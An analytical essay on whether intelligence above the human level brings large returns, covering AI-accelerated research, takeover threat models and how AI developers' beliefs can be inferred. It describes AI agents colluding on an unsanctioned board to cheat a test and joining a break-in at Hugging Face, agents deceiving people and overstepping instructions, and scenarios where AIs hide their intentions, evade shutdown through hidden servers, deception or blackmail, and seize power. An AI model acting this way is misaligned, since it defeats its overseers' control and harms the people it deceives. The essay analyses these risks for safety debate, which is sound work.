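If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI capability comes from training compute and from better software. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit each per year. If total progress doubles to four units a year while training compute still adds only one, software has to add three, triple its earlier rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the compute doesn't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

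Easy ideas also run out sooner when everyone works faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more help every month. Cotra's rough final figure is ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers became much more productive would also have strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiment compute is a different quantity. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the resulting speedup. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI. Accounting for experiment compute also lowers Cotra's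 estimate considerably. Labour has to grow ninefold to triple software progress with no extra chips, but only threefold if experiment compute triples as well.

Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from a record of what the company did. Chips are expensive, and using more for experiments can leave fewer for customers or for training. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* shows that spending rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but not how much of it went to experiments. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to share three measurements, including compute allocation. A detailed history of that allocation could settle much of this disagreement.

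The answer matters because the chips that run copies of an AI count as part of its intelligence, while the chips that run its experiments are a separate resource. If Tadepalli is right, a large part of what looks like a return to intelligence came from having more chips for experiments, although the company might never have added them without AI to use them.

### Faster research or better ideas?

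Even if AI accounts for all of METR's result, that result is little evidence of whether minds above the human level would achieve much more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Since AI has yet to match the best researchers at the most important work, its performance can't show how much would be gained by surpassing them. Cotra's own comparison is with researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. They get more done, but their ideas are no better than before.

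The amount of code a company writes has the same weakness as a measure. A team might test many more ideas because code takes less time to write, and still find good ones no more often than it used to. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate from the amount of code how much AI speeds up researchers, using assumptions that some colleagues reject. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can speed up the other half, even instant programming can at most double the amount of code. A larger increase would suggest that AI is helping with other work too, unless much of the code has little value.

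Test scores alone can't be used to tell whether AI sped up a laboratory's progress through better judgement or just through more experiments. If AI runs four times as many experiments as people did, on more chips, and the success rate halves, progress doubles without providing any evidence about the value of better judgement. The scores would look identical if AI ran the same number of experiments as people did, on the same chips, and twice as many succeeded, but that result would be evidence of the value of better judgement.

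The distinction may matter less for takeoff than for measuring returns. A feedback loop that starts with faster and more numerous AI researchers could later produce ones with better research taste than any human, and METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the coming year. But AI research is unusually well suited to AI, because experiments are mostly software and many results can be scored. Chalmers distinguishes the capacity that improves itself from the capacities people care about, and in this case an AI could become very good at raising those scores long before it became equally good at running a hospital.

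A company could measure the value of research taste directly by giving its best researchers and its best AI the same number of chips for the same few months, letting each choose the experiments, and having identical software carry them out. If the AI's choices repeatedly produced larger improvements, that would be evidence of returns to quality of thought above the human level. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether those returns were growing or shrinking.

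## Does the danger from AI depend on large returns?

Faster AI research would bring dangerous systems sooner, but an AI doesn't have to be far more intelligent than people to be dangerous. Some of the main threats depend much more than others on large returns to intelligence above the human level.

| Threat | What AI would have to provide | Need for large returns |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist misuses AI | Expert help for someone who lacks the skill | None |
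| A state or company seizes power | Obedient workers and a lead over rivals | Little at home, more abroad |
| Very many human-level AIs take over | Numbers and coordination | None for quality of thought, but numbers must bring power |
| One AI with a small lead takes over | Technologies and plans that nobody can foresee | High |

Amodei argues that few people have both the ability and the desire to cause a massacre, because someone who can make a dangerous virus is usually a disciplined professional with a lot to lose. AI that merely matched such a professional could give the ability to everyone else. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 100 million adults know how to make such a virus, and one adult in a million wants to. If skill and malice are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01, and it rises to 100 if AI gives everyone the skill.

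Amodei concedes that many people who would misuse AI might lack the patience for months of work. Greater intelligence could still make misuse worse. One of his examples is mirror life, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones, which might spread uncontrollably because nothing could digest them. Scientists warned in 2024 that people could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than those of early 2026 might discover how to do it much sooner.

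A dictator today needs soldiers, police officers and censors, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems that did those jobs as well as people and always obeyed would remove that check, even if they were no more intelligent than the people they replaced. Conquering other countries is harder, because they may have AI too. Amodei thinks a state with a "country of geniuses" would outsmart its rivals as easily as humans outsmart mice, but this assumes that the rivals have nothing similar. If their AI is six months behind, the returns to intelligence determine how large an advantage the leading state has.

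### One system with a small lead

Bostrom fears that a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the size of the lead needed depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might fail today. Domination can also be much harder than destruction, and an AI that wiped out both civilisation and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

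Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and MIRI's *The Problem* present an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. AI will not stop at the level of the best human experts.
2. A system well above that level will find technologies and plans that people cannot foresee.
3. These will be powerful enough to outweigh the money, factories and armies that people start with. (This step needs large returns.)
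4. The system will hide its abilities and intentions until it can win.
5. It will therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone can stop it.
6. If its goals conflict with human survival, people will lose and will not get another try.

The third step is easy to accept if the gap between AI and humans is enormous. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon imagined an AI as far above us as we are above ants and thought it would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. It is much less obvious that an AI slightly better than the best humans would have one.

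Finding a plan that surprises an opponent is also easier than finding one that defeats them. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a strong chess engine, which can be expected to beat a human even though nobody can predict its moves. That expectation is safe when both sides start with the same pieces. With a large enough handicap, the engine will lose even though it still plays moves that no grandmaster foresees.

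MIRI's main reason for expecting a decisive advantage is faster technological innovation. As a minimum, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, which gives them about 200 years of thinking every week. It compares fighting them to an 11th-century army fighting a modern one. MIRI admits that the need to run experiments would slow these scientists, as it does in biology. It therefore expects a superintelligence to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and build things much faster than large machines.

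An AI may not need to own much at the start if it can use what people own. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to the book, suggests that it could run on our computers and use existing robots and DNA laboratories to build better ones. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* offers a historical parallel in Hernán Cortés, who defeated the far more numerous Aztecs with a small expeditionary force, good timing and alliances with peoples who resented Aztec rule. Tens of thousands of these allies fought alongside his soldiers, so the army that won was not small. He did not need to be more intelligent than the Aztecs to win.

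### Very many systems with human abilities

Holden Karnofsky argues in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could win without being more intelligent than people. He assumes only that each AI can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and that for some reason the AIs coordinate against us. He leaves aside what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking software worldwide or inventing cheap weapons that overpower any army.

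Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. If a training run uses as much computing as one copy would use in 300 million years, the same chips can afterwards run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by Cotra to arrive at several hundred million copies. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and do research on how to run more copies on each chip.

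The number is uncertain, partly because Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book guesses that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Amodei imagines 50 million geniuses who think ten times as fast as we do, and so would do as much thinking as 500 million people. He writes that they would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to.

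People could respond by switching off the servers, but Karnofsky expects the AIs to find some that nobody would think of switching off. They could use payment, deception or blackmail to get people to rent property for them, or make it look as if a company's machines were still doing the company's work. Raising money may not be difficult. AI Frontiers mentions an AI with an account on X that asked for donations to hire a server, and held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency by September 2025. Meanwhile, companies and armies would keep giving AIs more work because it was profitable, until the AIs controlled enough robots, drones and computers to win.

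Numbers and coordination already mattered in July 2026. According to Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There is less evidence that AI would try to seize power for its own sake. METR's *June 2026 progress report*, published before the break-in, found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

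Karnofsky's argument doesn't require minds better than ours, so someone who accepts Chollet's upper bound on intelligence can still accept the argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also puts less weight than some earlier work on recursive self-improvement and on one actor dominating the world. People could lose control without an attack if companies and governments replaced them with cheaper machines one job at a time until nobody depended on their work or consent.

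Karnofsky's argument still depends on large returns to numbers. A hundred million AIs would achieve little if they couldn't buy machines, hire people or break into anything, just as a hundred million extra scientists would achieve very little in a laboratory with one microscope. Copies of one AI also share its weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool all of them.

### What an AI would have to overcome

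Understanding AI's review *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* expects AI to surpass human intelligence but doubts that it would become powerful enough to kill everyone. It argues that chess players start with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. The physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers of Bletchley Park helped to win the Second World War but gained little political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments could enrich uranium and intercept messages on a huge scale, so the power went to Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman.

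But those scientists wanted the same victory as their leaders, and other people guarded the bombs and flew the planes. If copies of one AI did the research, guarded the bombs and flew the planes, its owners would have much less protection. They would first have to give it all those jobs, though, and they could do so slowly or refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that gradual adoption gives people and institutions time to adapt. In Karnofsky's scenario, they might waste that time because AIs waiting for an opportunity behave well and make money for their owners.

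Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what an AI will turn into, because training is as complex as evolution. The reviewer replies that living things, battles and elections are complex too, so by the same reasoning a superintelligence should have trouble predicting them and would need slow experiments to learn more. This difficulty protects us better against domination than against destruction. An AI that intends to rule the world has to anticipate how billions of people will react over years, while one that only has to cause enormous damage could release a disease that spreads by itself.

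People defending against a rogue AI would also have AI. Someone playing against a chess engine can get an even chance by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. The reviewer argues that a rogue AI would similarly have to outsmart people advised by the second-best AI, which would probably be only a few months behind.

Amodei doubts that such a balance of power would be reliable. AI companies use similar training methods, and most systems may descend from a few base models, so they could all go wrong in the same way. A small number of hostile AIs could also choose weapons that are easier to use than to stop. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to succeed.

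Suppose defenders stop 99.5 percent of attacks. If they face 1,000 independent attacks, their chance of stopping them all is less than 1 percent. But if people shut the attacker down after its first failure, it gets only one try, with a 0.5 percent chance of success. So the defenders' prospects depend heavily on whether they notice a failed attack and can identify the system responsible.

### Speed, surprise and early warnings

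Large returns would make a short lead much more dangerous. Suppose the best AI is three months ahead of the next. If it advances military technology ten times as fast as people do, the speed-up Amodei expects in biology, its lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. An army with weapons two and a half years out of date can still fight. At MIRI's rate of 200 years of progress a week, the same lead equals 2,600 years. Even if testing slowed progress to a hundredth of that rate, the lead would equal 26 years, which could decide a war.

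Attacks would also be harder to anticipate. AIs with human abilities would probably rely on known methods, such as hacking, bribery and engineered viruses, so better computer security and checks on DNA orders should help. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a massive effort of this kind would help much against a hostile AI smarter than humans. Their pessimism makes sense if such an AI could find kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, but not if it could only carry out familiar ones faster.

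Large returns would also make early warnings less useful. Human-level AIs would need time to collect money, servers and allies. This would leave traces, and some of the AIs would probably act too early and fail. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars and revolutions can start quickly once people see a chance to win. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. MIRI also thinks that tests on weaker systems would reveal little about how a system would behave once it could really take over, so developers would have to get its goals right on the first try.

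Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, objects that this assumes a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. Yudkowsky denies that his case depends on a fast takeoff. Many other safety researchers worry about AI takeover but don't expect one system to pull rapidly ahead of everyone. Even the relatively extreme scenario *AI 2027* has several competing AIs that become more capable and more power-seeking over years, so people get plenty of chances to catch them.

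Collier's objection is convincing against the claim that people get a single try, because they can learn a lot from a system only slightly weaker than the one they fear. It is less reassuring about the danger as a whole. If AIs improve steadily while taking over more of the world's work, people could notice every warning and still find it too expensive to switch them off.

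## Do AI developers hold the belief, and how can one tell?

The leaders of AI companies often talk about superintelligence, but they seldom say how much more a mind far above the human level could achieve than a human-level one. Outsiders have to infer their views from other evidence, all of which can be misleading.

| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Definitions | "Superintelligence" sometimes means a system barely better than experts |
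| Forecasts | People with opposite views of intelligence can make the same forecast |
| Assumptions in safety papers | People also prepare for things they don't expect |
| Spending | AI at the human level could already repay it |
| Public commitments | Companies can drop them for unrelated reasons |
| Staff testimony | It is often second-hand |
| Surveys | They ask how good AI will get or how fast technology will move, but not how the two are linked |

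Forecasts are the easiest evidence to misread, because people with different beliefs can make the same forecast. Suppose three executives all predict that AI will cure a certain cancer in ten years. The first thinks nobody will manage to build an AI much smarter than the best doctors. The second expects far smarter AI, but thinks it will have to wait for the same slow trials as everyone else. The third thinks such an AI could find the cure in two years if it experimented on people without their consent, but expects society to forbid this. Only the third believes both that such an AI is practical to build and that it could achieve much more.

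A developer's spending on computing doesn't clearly show whether it expects large returns to intelligence beyond the human level. Workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so an AI that could do a tenth of their work, no better than they do, might justify trillions of dollars' worth of chips. Cautious spending doesn't reveal much either. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discusses whether Anthropic is buying too little computing power, given how soon Amodei expects a "country of geniuses". *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* agrees that the company's actions don't fully match his optimism, but points out that overextending can ruin a company growing tenfold a year. If a company with $10 billion in revenue expects $100 billion next year, it might order $80 billion of computing. If the tenfold growth takes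 two years, next year's revenue is only about $32 billion and the company can't pay. So an executive who is certain about the technology but unsure of the date has good reason to order less.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. This suggests that other uses of the computing power mattered more to OpenAI at the time, but not that its leaders had stopped expecting superintelligence.

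### Amodei's remarks from 2013 to 2017

Amodei's views are the best documented. In 2026 a critic argued that many people's relationship with Anthropic rests on the false belief that Amodei believes in superintelligence. The critic defined believing in superintelligence roughly as thinking that returns to intelligence past the human level are large and that a superintelligent system is practical to build. The critic's evidence goes back more than a decade.

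On October 27, 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and two others to discuss the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute, which later published a summary (MIRI 2014). In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei and Yudkowsky discuss an imaginary AI that only answers questions. Amodei said that people would always be able to shut it off. Yudkowsky answered that they would first ask the AI what would happen if they did, and it might reply that tiny robots would consume the earth. Amodei thought they should shut it off anyway, unless they had very good reason to trust its concepts, values and honesty.

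Someone who expected a mind vastly more intelligent than ours might doubt that its users would still want to shut it off. But Amodei also conceded in the same conversation that an AI that cared only about making paperclips might win too quickly to need a deep understanding of people. That remark would make little sense if he thought extra intelligence brought little power.

He was more sceptical about molecule-sized computers. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so he argued that such machines could be much faster only if someone also invented a kind of computing that avoids erasing bits. His doubt concerned physics rather than intelligence, and his 2024 essay includes the same energy limit among the physical laws it mentions.

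The critic concedes that the transcript as a whole doesn't strongly support the conclusion. MIRI also edited and paraphrased the transcript, so it is a poor basis for arguments about Amodei's exact words.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper with Amodei as first author, discusses accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. It argues that researchers can study accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents. Amodei, by then at OpenAI, made a similar argument in an interview with jefftk (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017). He said that the research most valuable for safety also helps with today's problems, and that people can pursue it like any other machine learning research. On a panel the same year, he suggested that developers may not need to build an AI that decides how to organise society, and might only need artifacts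 that "perform particular engineering tasks".

These remarks show which problems Amodei thought people should work on, and only indirectly what he thought a superintelligence could do. Together they are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they may share a cause. Suppose someone who doubts large returns has an 80 percent chance of making a remark like these, and someone who accepts them has a 60 percent chance. Starting from even odds, one such remark raises the probability that the speaker is a doubter to 57 percent, and five independent remarks raise it to 81 percent. But if all five come from a single habit, such as avoiding speculation in public, the last four add nothing and the probability stays at 57 percent. One person who replied to the critic described this habit at Anthropic, saying that people there think they should be able to back up their public statements.

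### "Diminishing returns to intelligence"

*Machines of Loving Grace* is better evidence because in it Amodei directly discusses the value of extra intelligence. In a footnote, he writes that powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI. He expects AI to "continue to get smarter quickly", but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease. He adds that even superintelligent particle physicists might not do drastically better without more data.

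In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, one commenter objects that Amodei appears to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, and sees no argument for why progress would stop there. A reply quotes a footnote from the essay that partly answers the objection. According to the footnote, AI does keep improving past that point, but the extra intelligence has little effect on the pace of science outside AI.

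Amodei was more explicit in an early 2026 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*. He talks about "the diminishing returns to intelligence" and doubts that a "machine God" would be much more effective at problems like curing disease than 100 million geniuses. He accepts that AI may surpass genius level, and says that in chess and Go "the intelligence ceiling is extremely high". But he thinks the real world imposes many limits, such as experiments and drug regulation. He also called talk of using a moon's worth of computation to build an AI god a little sensationalistic. Yudkowsky had mentioned a moon-sized computer at the 2013 meeting, so Amodei has long known this kind of argument.

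These are his clearest statements about returns above the level of genius, and they support the critic. Other statements from the same months seem to support the opposite view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei writes that AI may be only one or two years from the point where one generation builds the next autonomously. He also asks readers to imagine people who are all "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, which is a higher standard than his usual one of being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

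The interview itself has such a passage. When Douthat asked about slowing down, Amodei said that the next most powerful model would be worth tens of trillions of dollars and could determine whether a country is the leading world power. If a single generation of AI can do that, its returns are enormous. But he may have meant the returns to reaching the genius level before anyone else, which could be large even if returns beyond that level are small.

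Readers therefore form opposite impressions of Amodei's view. The podcaster Liron Shapira, in *What Dario Amodei Misses in The Adolescence*, says Amodei expects a superintelligence singularity within a couple of years. A change of mind by Amodei is unlikely to explain the contrast with the critic's view, since Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found Amodei's essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements.

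### Four explanations for what he says

One person who replied to the critic suggested dividing the question into three parts: how intelligent AI can become, how strongly the world resists change, and how far people and AIs will choose to hold back. Amodei has commented on each.

| Part of the question | What Amodei has said | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable intelligence | AI will keep getting smarter quickly and may soon build its own successor | No ceiling at the human level |
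| The world's resistance | Experiments, laws and missing data limit even a superintelligence | Strong resistance, at least in science and medicine |
| Voluntary restraint | An AI that didn't have to care about people could go to Mars and build its own society | Some of the slowness is a choice |

The simplest explanation for Amodei's remarks is that he does expect superintelligence, but thinks it will take effect more slowly than the critic does. Several people made this point, and one argued that a country of geniuses clearly meets the critic's own definition of superintelligence. The critic replied that the definition was then at fault, so some of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. The critic meant a mind so intelligent that it could quickly get around what look like fundamental bottlenecks, for example by developing machines that build things atom by atom in much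 less than a couple of decades.

A second explanation is that he wants AI to be used with restraint. In another footnote to the 2024 essay, he expects some readers to find his predictions tame, and answers that "tame is good from a societal perspective" because people can handle only so much change at once. He told Douthat that there is a limit to how fast AI can improve society in a humane way. Such restraint could explain why hospitals and courts change slowly, but not why AI would stay near the genius level, because Amodei doesn't expect companies and governments to stop there. He told Douthat he would support a slowdown if the United States and China could both verify it, but that an agreement not to build the next most powerful model was not going to happen.

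He may also be choosing his words strategically. He writes in the essay that he avoids "sci-fi" language because it puts most people off and makes them take the subject less seriously. But he has also said publicly that a country of geniuses could take over the world, so he doesn't avoid every alarming or strange idea. He could be hiding a belief in much larger returns, but hiding that while speaking openly about a takeover would be oddly selective.

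The last explanation is that Amodei leaves the question to others. He may feel responsible for the systems that Anthropic plans to build, think that future people and AIs will have to deal with whatever comes after them, and see speculation about those later systems as a distraction from more urgent problems. This explanation is hard to test because it mostly predicts that he will say nothing about them. It also fits badly with his forecast that AI may soon build its own successor, since the later systems could then arrive within a few years.

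The critic also relied on several Anthropic employees who had reportedly said that Amodei was less convinced about superintelligence than they were. No employee had told the critic otherwise, and another person who had talked to Anthropic staff had the same impression. This evidence is second-hand and paraphrased, and it compares Amodei with colleagues who may be unusually convinced. He could be less convinced than they are and still hold the belief strongly.

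The evidence suggests that Amodei expects AI to become much smarter than people, with large returns up to roughly the level of a country of geniuses. Above that level, he seems to expect small further returns in fields such as medicine, where experiments and institutions limit the speed of progress. The critic is therefore probably right that Amodei doesn't share the critic's picture of superintelligence. But it would be wrong to conclude that Amodei expects AI to stop at the human level, or that he considers AI slightly above that level harmless.

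### Other developers

Public disagreements between the heads of AI companies are mostly about dates. At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Amodei stood by his prediction that AI could perform at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AI reaching human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, because the natural sciences are harder for AI than coding and mathematics. In the transcript published by the newsletter A Letter a Day, Amodei says he expects models that are good at coding and AI research to speed up the development of the next models. Hassabis could expect the same process to happen a few years later, so their forecasts don't show which of them expects larger returns to intelligence.

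Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable people. The paper's reasons are that AI is already superhuman in some narrow domains, that systems are becoming more general, and that nobody has given a principled argument for why progress should stop at that point. It also says that automated research could plausibly speed up progress.

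This assumption is about how capable AI could become, not how much it could achieve with that capability. An AI could be far better than any person at designing experiments and still be limited by having only one microscope. The assumption is also a basis for planning, and people can plan for very capable AI while thinking it unlikely, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. It does show that the company's safety researchers consider superhuman AI likely enough to prepare for.

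OpenAI has said more about effects. In *Governance of Superintelligence*, from May 2023, its leaders wrote that superintelligence would be more powerful than any technology humanity had dealt with. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. When OpenAI announced its team for controlling superintelligence that July, it said the technology could help solve many of the world's most important problems but could also lead to human extinction.

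Later statements are less consistent. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called OpenAI a superintelligence research company before anything else, and raised the possibility of doing a decade of research in a month. That would be 120 times the normal pace, whereas Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up in biology. But Altman also wrote that ChatGPT was already, in some sense, more powerful than any human who had ever lived, which relies on a very broad definition of power. In November 2025 OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic, but also remarked that daily life had largely carried on as normal after AI seemed to pass the Turing test.

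In February 2026 Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. His examples were an AI that could run a major company better than any executive and do better research than the best scientists. An AI only slightly better than the best people could meet that standard. By July, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he was talking to the White House about tools that would let the government slow AI development if necessary. This suggests that he takes the danger seriously, but human-level AI could also be a reason for such tools.

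The clearest sign of belief in very large returns comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with superintelligence as its only intended product. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined an AI running on a continent-sized computer cluster. He thought it could be extremely powerful, and that it would help if somebody could cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence. A cap would be of little use if intelligence stopped bringing power soon after the human level. But a continent-sized cluster would have a great many chips, so Sutskever may have been thinking partly of how many AIs it could run and how fast, and not only of how intelligent they would be.

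Other companies use "superintelligence" for something more modest. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta describes an assistant that knows its user well and helps them reach their goals, create things and be a better friend. Axios reports that in July 2026 he presented wide access to such assistants as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Wide access can protect people only if somebody with slightly better AI can't easily overpower everyone else. Zuckerberg may therefore expect a lead in AI to bring fairly small returns, or he may not have considered the question in those terms.

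Microsoft has used the phrase "medical superintelligence" for work on diagnosis. Its 2025 system solved about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20 percent for doctors who were not allowed to consult colleagues, books or AI. That is impressive, but diagnosis is one task, and the doctors would presumably have done better with their usual resources. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, writes that the company wants systems that work within limits, and rejects building an unbounded, highly autonomous one because it might be impossible to control. So a company can use "superintelligence" for something modest even though its leader takes the stronger possibility seriously.

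### What surveys ask

AI researchers have answered questions that come close to the subject. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 of them in 2022, and asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were:

| Outcome | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines vastly better than people at every profession | 10% | 60% |
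| Technology improving dramatically faster, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |

The researchers considered a dramatic acceleration of technological progress more likely than vastly superhuman machines. Perhaps many of them thought that machines only moderately better than people could cause this acceleration if there were many of them and they worked fast. The survey can't confirm this, because it had no question about how much the acceleration depended on intelligence above the human level.

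In a larger survey the following year, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), researchers considered an argument for an intelligence explosion, which was that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Slightly more than half gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. Someone could reject it because chips are scarce and still expect enormous returns to any superintelligence that people eventually built.

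According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for international tools to slow development if AI begins to advance beyond human control. However, they could have signed because they feared large numbers of human-level AIs, without expecting much from smarter ones.

Neither survey asks directly about returns to intelligence. A better question would hold everything else fixed:

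> Two drug-development institutes have the same laboratories, money, human staff and legal permissions. Each is run by a million copies of an AI, and all the copies work at the same speed. The first institute's AI matches the best human experts. The second's outperforms those experts as reliably as they outperform an average professional in their field. If the first institute would take ten years to cure a disease, how long would the second take?

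An answer of nine years implies small returns to intelligence, and an answer of one year implies large ones. The wording avoids phrases such as "ten times smarter", which have no agreed meaning, but one expert can reliably outperform another even when the difference in skill is tiny. The survey should repeat the question for AI research, military technology and politics. It should also ask how the answer would change if neither institute had to obey any laws, and how likely it is that somebody will build the second AI by 2040. These follow-up questions separate the limits the world places on what intelligence can achieve from voluntary restraint, and both from what is practical to build.

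For example, an executive who expects superintelligence but thinks it will add little might answer nine years and give an 80 percent chance that the second AI will exist by 2040. Another might answer one year but give only a 5 percent chance, because they think superintelligence would add a great deal but doubt that anyone will build it soon. Amodei's interview suggests that his answer for drugs would be closer to nine years than to one. He has said much less about what the second AI would add in a war.

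## What does the belief change in safety priorities and timelines?

Two imaginary AI companies, Steep and Level, each expect to build human-level AI in January 2029, and each is a few months ahead of its rivals. They agree that AI far above the human level is practical to build, and disagree only about what it could achieve. Steep expects it to do far more than human-level AI could, while Level expects it to do only slightly more because experiments, factories and laws will hold it back.

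### One starting date, three timelines

"AI timelines" can mean the date when AI reaches the human level, the time it then takes to get far above that level, or the time until the world has changed greatly. Steep and Level agree on when AI will reach the human level, but because of their beliefs they forecast everything after that very differently.

Suppose that getting from human-level AI to AI far above it requires ten years of research at today's pace, and that human-level AI makes research five times as fast. On the Level view, smarter AI researchers would not speed it up further, so the work takes two years. On the Steep view, the improved AI makes research another 1.5 times as fast after each of those ten years' worth of progress, so the work takes about seven months.

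Suppose also that human-level AI would need ten years to cure most major diseases. Steep thinks AI far above the human level could do it in two, and Level thinks it would need nine. The last column of the table is for someone who agrees with Steep about AI research and with Level about medicine.

| | Steep | Level | Fast research, slow medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | January 2029 | January 2029 | January 2029 |
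| AI far above the human level | August 2029 | January 2031 | August 2029 |
| Most major diseases cured | June 2031 | March 2038 | January 2038 |

In the last column, AI gets far above the human level 17 months sooner than Level expects, but the cures arrive only about two months sooner. So someone can expect superintelligence within months of human-level AI and still expect the cures to take most of a decade.

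Amodei's published views come closest to this combination. He thinks AI may soon build its own successor, but he expects a century's worth of progress in biology to take 5 to 10 years. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the same range for curing most major diseases.

Amodei's forecast and *AI 2027*, which people often contrast, cover different kinds of change. His 5 to 10 years are the time medicine takes to change. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI matches the best programmers in March 2027 and takes nine months to get far above the human level, becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The two forecasts disagree more clearly about what happens afterwards. In the scenario's worse ending, AI builds a vast robot economy and kills nearly everyone in 2030, less than three years after becoming superintelligent. Even in this scenario, changing the physical world takes much longer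 than improving the AI.

### Which alignment problems come first

Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Level would start with the faults of existing models, such as lying, cheating on tests and helping each other break rules. If AI far above the human level can do only slightly more than human-level AI, methods that work on today's systems have a good chance of working on later ones.

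Amodei's priorities are similar. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have learned much about alignment from the models of the time. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His most urgent example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. The swarm would not need to think better than people to do this.

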